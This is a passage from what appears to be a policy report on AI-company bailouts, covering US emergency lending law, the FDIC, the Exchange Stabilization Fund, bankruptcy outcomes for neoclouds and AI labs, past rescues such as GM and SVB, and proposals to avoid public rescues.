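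A rescue is easiest to justify in a panic, when lenders cut off sound companies along with unsound ones. Construction of a data centre with a paying tenant might then stop halfway because its owner couldn't refinance. If the government made a temporary loan at a high interest rate and received shares in return, it could save the project and even make a profit. The case is much weaker for a company that loses money in good times. OpenAI expects to spend far more cash than it generates through 2030, so a rescuer might have to keep funding it for years.

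### Can a government promise never to rescue?

Before a crisis, a government has good reason to promise that it won't help, because lenders will be more careful if they believe the promise. Once the loans have gone bad, the main benefit of keeping the promise is more careful lending in some later boom. If a rescue would cost taxpayers $20 billion and prevent $100 billion of damage, refusing it would leave the country $80 billion worse off that year. Lenders can foresee this, so they may not believe the promise.

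In 2008, American investors saw the Treasury back Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which finance home loans, even though both companies had told buyers of their bonds that the government did not guarantee the debt.

Luckey (2026) notes in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* that the House resolution is nonbinding. Even a law against bailouts would bind only until Congress passed another law overriding it. Investors can still learn something from the resolution about the lawmakers who would vote on a bailout, particularly after the midterms. Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*, expects Waters to chair the Financial Services Committee in the new House. If statements like the resolution cut the expected chance of rescue in the earlier example from one in three to one in six, fair compensation would rise from 1.2 points to 1.5, and the company would pay $30 million more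 a year.

The credibility of a promise not to bail out AI firms depends on who is failing. A refusal to save a single lab or neocloud is quite believable, because competitors could take over its customers and equipment. It is also more believable because a rescue might not prevent much damage. If AI earns too little to pay for the data centres, public money can repay lenders but can't create demand for more data centres.

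A refusal to support large banks that had lost money on AI would be much harder to believe, because the old reasons for protecting banks would still apply. The resolution opposes rescuing insolvent firms, those that owe more than they own, which leaves some room to support a bank that is solvent but short of cash in a panic. In the first days of a crisis, officials often can't tell whether a bank is insolvent or only short of cash, and they may lend before they know.

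The labs' strategic value could also make a promise of no bailouts less credible. A president who would let one lab fail might not let the last few American labs fail while Chinese labs kept operating. The government could still save the labs' technology and let their creditors take losses, but creditors would have to believe that officials would do this under pressure.

A government can make its promise not to bail out AI firms more believable by making the promise easier to keep. If banks and insurers have enough capital to absorb their AI losses, officials have less to fear from letting the borrowers go bankrupt. The House resolution calls for similar protection for workers, with benefits that start automatically in a downturn. A bankruptcy plan that keeps a lab's computers running would also help, because customers could keep using its models while creditors disputed the remaining assets.

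## What authorities could legally do in a crisis, and what precedent suggests

If a neocloud ran out of money, the Federal Reserve could not lawfully create a lending programme just to save it. The Fed could lend to the neocloud's bank the same day and, with the Treasury's approval, support the corporate bond market as a whole. Most of the limits on rescuing a single company date from 2010, when Congress responded to the 2008 bailouts.

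### Emergency loans from the Fed

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed lend outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In 2007–09 the Fed used this power to lend to financial firms that weren't banks, for the first time since the 1930s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020). For example, it lent about $29 billion to a vehicle that took over assets of the investment bank Bear Stearns so that JPMorgan would buy the rest.

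The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 narrowed the power. Under the text that the Federal Reserve publishes, an emergency loan has to meet these conditions:

- At least five members of the Fed's board vote for the programme, and the Treasury Secretary approves it in advance.
- The programme has "broad-based eligibility", which rules out one designed to help a single company avoid bankruptcy or to take assets off its balance sheet.
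- The borrower is not insolvent and cannot get adequate credit from banks.
- The collateral is good enough to protect taxpayers from losses.
- The Fed tells Congress within seven days who borrowed and on what terms, and sends updates every 30 days.

A loan like the one for Bear Stearns would now be illegal because the Federal Reserve cannot set up an emergency lending programme for a single company. That ban and the requirement for Treasury approval were both still in the U.S. Code in May 2026. Reporting to Congress on a programme can continue for years. The Federal Reserve's *Periodic Report* (2026) was still providing updates in March on a facility from the pandemic.

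The statute treats a company as insolvent only once it is in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding, so a company that owes more than it owns might still qualify if it hasn't filed for bankruptcy. The Fed's own rules are stricter. They exclude borrowers that have recently stopped paying their debts and require at least five eligible borrowers.

A programme for all neoclouds could easily have five eligible borrowers. But the Fed's rules also require a programme to serve a market or sector of the financial system, and neoclouds are computer rental businesses rather than financial firms. Steven Kelly of Yale's Program on Financial Stability told Wharton that the emergency lending law is "pretty explicit", but that a programme set up to benefit one industry, such as green energy, could give grounds for a legal challenge. A programme for AI companies would have the same weakness. Collateral would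 also be a problem, because a struggling neocloud has usually already pledged its best chips and contracts to other lenders.

### Banks and other lenders

The Fed has much more freedom to help banks. A bank can borrow against loans it can't sell quickly through the discount window, the Fed's regular lending facility for banks. If a bank pledged $1 billion of data-centre loans and the Fed valued them at 70 cents on the dollar, the bank could borrow $700 million. It would still own the loans and bear any losses on them, so the discount window helps a bank that is short of cash but doesn't replace lost capital.

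If a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) pays depositors up to $250,000 each and normally must choose the cheapest way of dealing with the rest. A "systemic risk exception" lets it protect larger depositors too. The FDIC's and the Fed's boards must both recommend this, by two-thirds of each board, and the Treasury Secretary must agree after consulting the president.

Authorities used the systemic risk exception in March 2023 for Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, and for Signature Bank. The FDIC estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion of losses that uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The FDIC recovers such losses through a charge on other banks. A new law requires a failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on how it supervised the bank. This may embarrass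 officials, but they can still use the exception.

Ramzanali (2026) points out in *After the AI Crash* that the government rescued Silicon Valley Bank's depositors even though the bank was not on the official list of systemically important institutions. Depositors at a mid-sized bank with heavy AI losses could reasonably expect the same treatment. Such a rescue would protect an AI start-up's deposits but would not repay its debts.

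In 2023 the Fed also offered all banks one-year loans against government-backed bonds, valuing the bonds at par, so a bank could borrow $100 against a $100 bond whose market price had fallen to $85. This was fairly safe because the bonds had lost value only because interest rates had risen, and they would still pay in full at maturity. The Fed couldn't safely do the same with data-centre loans, whose prices may have fallen because the borrowers are likely to default.

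Dodd-Frank created a process called orderly liquidation for large financial companies that aren't insured banks. The FDIC takes over the company, removes the managers responsible, and makes shareholders and creditors bear the losses. The Treasury can lend money to keep essential operations going, and if the company's assets don't cover the loan, other large financial companies pay the rest. Nobody has ever used the process. It covers companies that get at least 85% of their revenue from finance, so it could apply to a large private credit manager but not to OpenAI or CoreWeave. A failing life insurer goes through its state's own process, even if federal officials invoke Dodd-Frank.

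### Treasury money, industrial loans and Congress

The least restricted source of public money is the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress created in 1934 to manage the dollar's exchange rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2026) says the Treasury Secretary can now use it quickly, with few restrictions and without congressional approval. In 2008 the Treasury used the fund to guarantee money market funds, a precedent that senators raised in a letter about Bitcoin published by the Senate Banking Committee. In 2025 the fund supported Argentina with a $20 billion credit line.

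A loan from the fund to an AI lab would stretch the law, which refers to orderly exchange arrangements. But the statute makes the Secretary's decisions final within the executive branch, and it might be hard to find anyone entitled to sue. The amount of money is a firmer limit. OpenAI's projected cash needs average about $56 billion a year through 2030, so a $20 billion loan would cover little more than four months.

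Other agencies can lend for particular purposes. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists a $1 billion federal loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, which will supply power for Microsoft's data centres. The Energy Department may make such loans only if it sees a reasonable prospect of repayment. The Defense Production Act lets the president lend, guarantee loans and buy goods to maintain industries needed for national defence, though Congress has to renew the act's main powers periodically. These laws are better suited to financing a power plant or a chip factory than to covering a failing lab's existing debts.

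Agencies can also help by becoming customers. If the Defense Department needed computing power and had the budget for it, it could sign a long contract with a financially weak neocloud, which could then borrow against the contract. This could keep the company in business without anyone calling it a bailout.

Congress can authorize almost anything else, but not always quickly. On September 29, 2008, the House voted down a $700 billion rescue fund, and the S&P 500 fell almost 9% that day. Congress passed a revised version four days later. The authority to start new rescues with that money expired in 2010.

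### Five precedents

| Case | Public money | Terms | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom, 2002 | None | Ordinary bankruptcy | Shareholders lost everything; most bondholders got about 36 cents on the dollar |
| Carmakers, 2008–14 | About $80 billion, including their finance arms | Bankruptcy for GM and Chrysler; the government took 61% of the new GM | Taxpayers lost about $9 billion; old shareholders and many creditors also lost |
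| Corporate bond facilities, 2020 | Up to $750 billion offered; about $14 billion spent | Purchases of bonds and bond funds | Taxpayers made no loss |
| Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, 2023 | $16.7 billion absorbed by the FDIC | All depositors protected | Other banks, through a special charge; shareholders and many bondholders |
| Intel, 2025 | $8.9 billion | About 10% of the shares, with no board seat | No creditor; existing shareholders owned a smaller percentage |

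WorldCom is the best evidence that a big technology network can keep running through a bankruptcy. The company had about $41 billion of debt when it filed in July 2002. Banks agreed to lend it up to $2 billion for its daily operations, and it emerged in 2004 as MCI, with less than $6 billion of debt. Its competitors complained that it could undercut them because it had shed most of its debt while they still had to pay theirs. A reorganized neocloud could undercut its competitors in the same way.

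General Motors also went bankrupt, in 2009, and the US government lent it about $30 billion to operate during the process because few private lenders could have provided that much. The money kept the factories open, but old shareholders lost nearly everything and bondholders got a minority of the new company's shares. Chrysler's secured lenders received about 29 cents on the dollar. A bailout can therefore preserve a business while imposing heavy losses on the people who financed it.

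The Open Markets Institute draws a harsher lesson from the airline rescue after the attacks of September 2001. Airlines had an unusually strong case for aid because the shock came from outside the industry, yet over the following years nearly every major one went bankrupt, sold itself to a rival, or both. In 2002 the government turned down United's request for a $1.8 billion loan guarantee. United filed for bankruptcy within days but kept flying, so travellers didn't need the government to save the airline's shareholders.

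The Intel deal is a poor model for a rescue because Intel could still pay its debts. Most of the government's money came from grants that Congress had already approved for chip factories. OpenAI has no similar unpaid grants that the government could exchange for shares.

### If a neocloud fails

Neither the Fed nor the FDIC could lend directly to a single failing neocloud. The company would most likely reorganize in Chapter 11 bankruptcy. There, a court can approve a new loan that ranks ahead of existing debts, and the company can keep its profitable contracts and drop the others.

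Suppose the neocloud owes $7 billion to lenders with a claim on its servers and $3 billion to ordinary bondholders. If the servers and customer contracts sell for $6 billion, the lenders get about 86 cents on the dollar. Unless the company owns something else, the bondholders and shareholders get nothing.

Landlords could lose much of their future rent if a tenant drops its lease in bankruptcy. The law generally limits their claim for that rent to one year's rent or 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, and never more than three years. For a lease with 16 years and $14 billion of rent remaining, 15% is 2.4 years, or about $2.1 billion. If ordinary creditors receive 20 cents on the dollar, the landlord would recover about $420 million and be left with an empty data centre. A special-purpose vehicle that had borrowed against the lease could soon default too, passing the loss to its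 banks or bondholders.

Those banks could use the discount window while they worked out their losses.

### If a leading lab can't meet its commitments

An AI lab may have issued few bonds but have promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power. It would probably try to renegotiate these contracts before filing for bankruptcy, and its suppliers would have good reason to agree. Suppose a cloud company has a $60 billion contract with the lab and could rent the same capacity to others for $40 billion. If the lab dropped the contract in bankruptcy, the cloud company would have a claim for the remaining $20 billion. If that claim paid 30 cents on the dollar, the company would recover $6 billion, for a total of $46 billion. It would therefore do better to accept any offer from the lab above $46 billion, provided the lab could pay.

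Losses would reach Oracle, CoreWeave and other suppliers first, then their lenders. Microsoft and Amazon could lose money both as suppliers and as shareholders in AI labs.

The government could block a sale of the lab to a foreign buyer on national security grounds. It could also buy more of the lab's services if agencies had budgets for them. A large loan or purchase of shares would almost certainly need new money from Congress, unless the Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund beyond its usual purpose. If Congress did act, officials could finance a restructuring in bankruptcy, as they did for GM in 2009, though a bankruptcy lasting many months would be riskier for a lab than for a carmaker because the lab's researchers could quit.

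### If the bond market seizes up

The Fed's powers are strongest when sound companies can't sell bonds because investors are panicking. It could cut interest rates and buy government bonds under its ordinary powers, but to buy corporate bonds it would have to use its emergency lending powers under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, as it did in 2020.

In March 2020, the Fed announced that it would lend to a special-purpose vehicle that would buy corporate bonds, and the Treasury put in money to absorb the first losses. The Congressional Budget Office's *Risk Sharing in the Federal Reserve's Emergency Lending Facilities* (2026) describes such arrangements among the Fed, the Treasury and banks. Spreads fell sharply before the vehicle had bought anything. Investors who believed somebody would buy their bonds no longer had to rush to sell.

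The 2020 terms would fit AI borrowers badly. The vehicle could buy individual bonds on the market only if they matured within five years, while many hyperscaler bonds last for decades. It also limited its holdings of any one company's debt to 1.5% of the vehicle's potential size, or about $11 billion. It could therefore have bought at most $68 billion of the six hyperscalers' debt, less than a quarter of what the Bank of England expects them to issue in 2026 alone. The Fed could write looser terms, but taxpayers would then bear more risk from a few companies.

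In December 2020 Congress barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to back a repeat of several pandemic programmes, including the corporate bond facilities. Officials could argue that a redesigned programme was not the same, or ask Congress for money. The law exempts a programme that lends to buyers of asset-backed securities, so the Fed could revive that one more easily and might include data-centre bonds.

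Bondholders who sold in the panic would not recover their losses, and taxpayers would lose money only if companies defaulted on bonds the vehicle owned. The pandemic facilities worked partly because most large borrowers expected to recover. If investors were selling because AI profits had fallen permanently, a promise to buy would not make the bonds safe, and holders would have a strong incentive to sell the worst ones to the government.

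### British and European law

Britain's rules are similar. The Bank of England can take over a failing bank and make its shareholders and creditors absorb losses, but an AI company would normally go through ordinary insolvency. Ministers can offer aid, but subsidy rules generally require a credible restructuring plan and a contribution from owners or creditors. Parliament can also legislate quickly, as it did in April 2025 when it passed a law in one day that let the government take control of operations at British Steel. Among lenders, insurers and pension funds can borrow from a Bank of England facility in a crisis against British government bonds, but not against data-centre loans.

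In the European Union, national governments usually need the European Commission's approval to rescue a company. Under the Commission's guidelines, rescue loans last up to six months, and a company that receives restructuring aid generally can't get more for ten years. When a bank goes through resolution, its shareholders and creditors normally have to absorb losses equal to at least 8% of its liabilities before governments put in public capital. The ECB has bought corporate bonds, but only those of issuers based in the euro area, so euro bonds issued directly by Amazon or Alphabet, which are American companies, would not have qualified.

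### Making a rescue unnecessary

The Open Markets Institute's 2026 proposals would let failing AI companies go bankrupt and direct public aid to workers, retirees, insurance policyholders and utility customers. The institute argues that Chapter 11 is adequate for a tech company that is short of cash. WorldCom's bankruptcy supports this. GM's is the main counterexample, because a company can't reorganize if nobody will finance it during bankruptcy. The government could keep a loan ready for such cases, provided the loan ranks ahead of existing debts.

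The institute also wants regulators to stop hyperscalers from buying failed labs and neoclouds cheaply. This would protect competition, but it could increase lenders' losses. If a hyperscaler would pay $8 billion for a neocloud's data centres and the next bidder would pay $5 billion, blocking the hyperscaler would cost creditors $3 billion. Regulators might do better to allow sales of individual sites than to ban every purchase.

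Other proposals target the financing. The institute would end circular deals that inflate earnings, close the loopholes that keep debt in separate vehicles, and require private lenders to disclose roughly as much as banks do. Ramzanali would ban circular equity financing, in which suppliers buy shares in their own customers, if it turned out to be a proximate cause of a crash. Chipmakers would then pay out their excess profits to shareholders, who could still invest in AI but would tend to spread their money more widely.

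A ban on supplier financing could slow investment, because some labs and neoclouds depend on suppliers' money. It could even stop data centres that customers would have paid for. Ramzanali's version would take effect only after a crash, so it would not slow investment during the boom, but it would also do nothing to limit that first crash. A disclosure rule would stop fewer projects, since it would block only those that investors turn down once they know the terms.

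Stricter supervision of lenders could also help. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can designate a non-bank financial company for supervision by the Fed. The company then faces tougher rules on capital and planning for its own failure. The Senate Banking Committee published a January 2026 letter from senators to the council's chair about AI companies' use of "complex and opaque debt markets".

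The Financial Stability Oversight Council couldn't designate a neocloud or an AI lab as systemically important, because neither is mainly a financial business. It could consider a large insurer or private credit firm. The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, but none was still designated by the end of 2018. MetLife won in court, while GE Capital sold most of its business. GE Capital's case suggests that designation can make a company less dangerous by giving it a reason to shrink. But a process that takes years and can end in court won't help much if AI loans are already going bad.

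### Conditions on aid and the danger of a total ban

If the government pays for a rescue, it can ask for something in return. Ramzanali suggests public shareholdings. Loan terms could also ban dividends until the company has repaid the loan. OpenAI's idea of giving the government a 5% stake would also apply to other leading AI companies, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Such donated stakes would give taxpayers part of the gains but set no terms for a later rescue.

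Taking shares in a company the government rescues does little to make lenders more careful. Suppose the government lends a failing company $5 billion and takes half its shares, and the company uses the loan to repay its bonds in full. The old shareholders have given up half the company, but the bondholders have learned that they can ignore the risk. If the bondholders must give up 40% of what they are owed before the government lends, they will charge the next company more interest. This condition works only if officials will insist on it in a crisis, when creditors may threaten to sue or to stop lending to other firms.

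In *No More Bailouts*, Epstein and Jarsulic (2026) propose that Congress act before a crisis to require failing AI companies and their creditors to go through bankruptcy, with no money from the Fed or the Treasury. In a wider crisis, the Fed could still cut rates and keep payments flowing, the FDIC would handle failed banks as usual, and public loans could go to small businesses and local governments. Their plan comes closest to separating AI companies from the markets around them. However, lending to small businesses is hard to do quickly. In 2020, the Fed's Main Street programme could have lent up to $600 billion but lent about $17.5 billion.

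A bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 4157, offers a model for such a ban: it would deny digital-asset firms any access to the Fed's emergency facilities or the Exchange Stabilization Fund. Copying it for AI would be difficult, because "AI company" could mean a neocloud, Microsoft, or a utility that powers data centres. AI borrowers also issue such a large share of new bonds that a programme excluding them all might fail to calm the market.

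The House resolution Casar introduced opposes special assistance to "insolvent artificial intelligence-related firms or financial firms with exposure" to AI. If "insolvent" applies only to the AI firms, the resolution also covers healthy banks, since nearly every large bank has some exposure. The resolution is nonbinding, but the same wording in a statute could stop the Fed from lending to a sound bank during a run.

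Congress has already tried a ban of this kind. After the Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds in 2008, Congress prohibited it from doing so again. When investors began pulling money out of money market funds in March 2020, Congress suspended the prohibition that same month.
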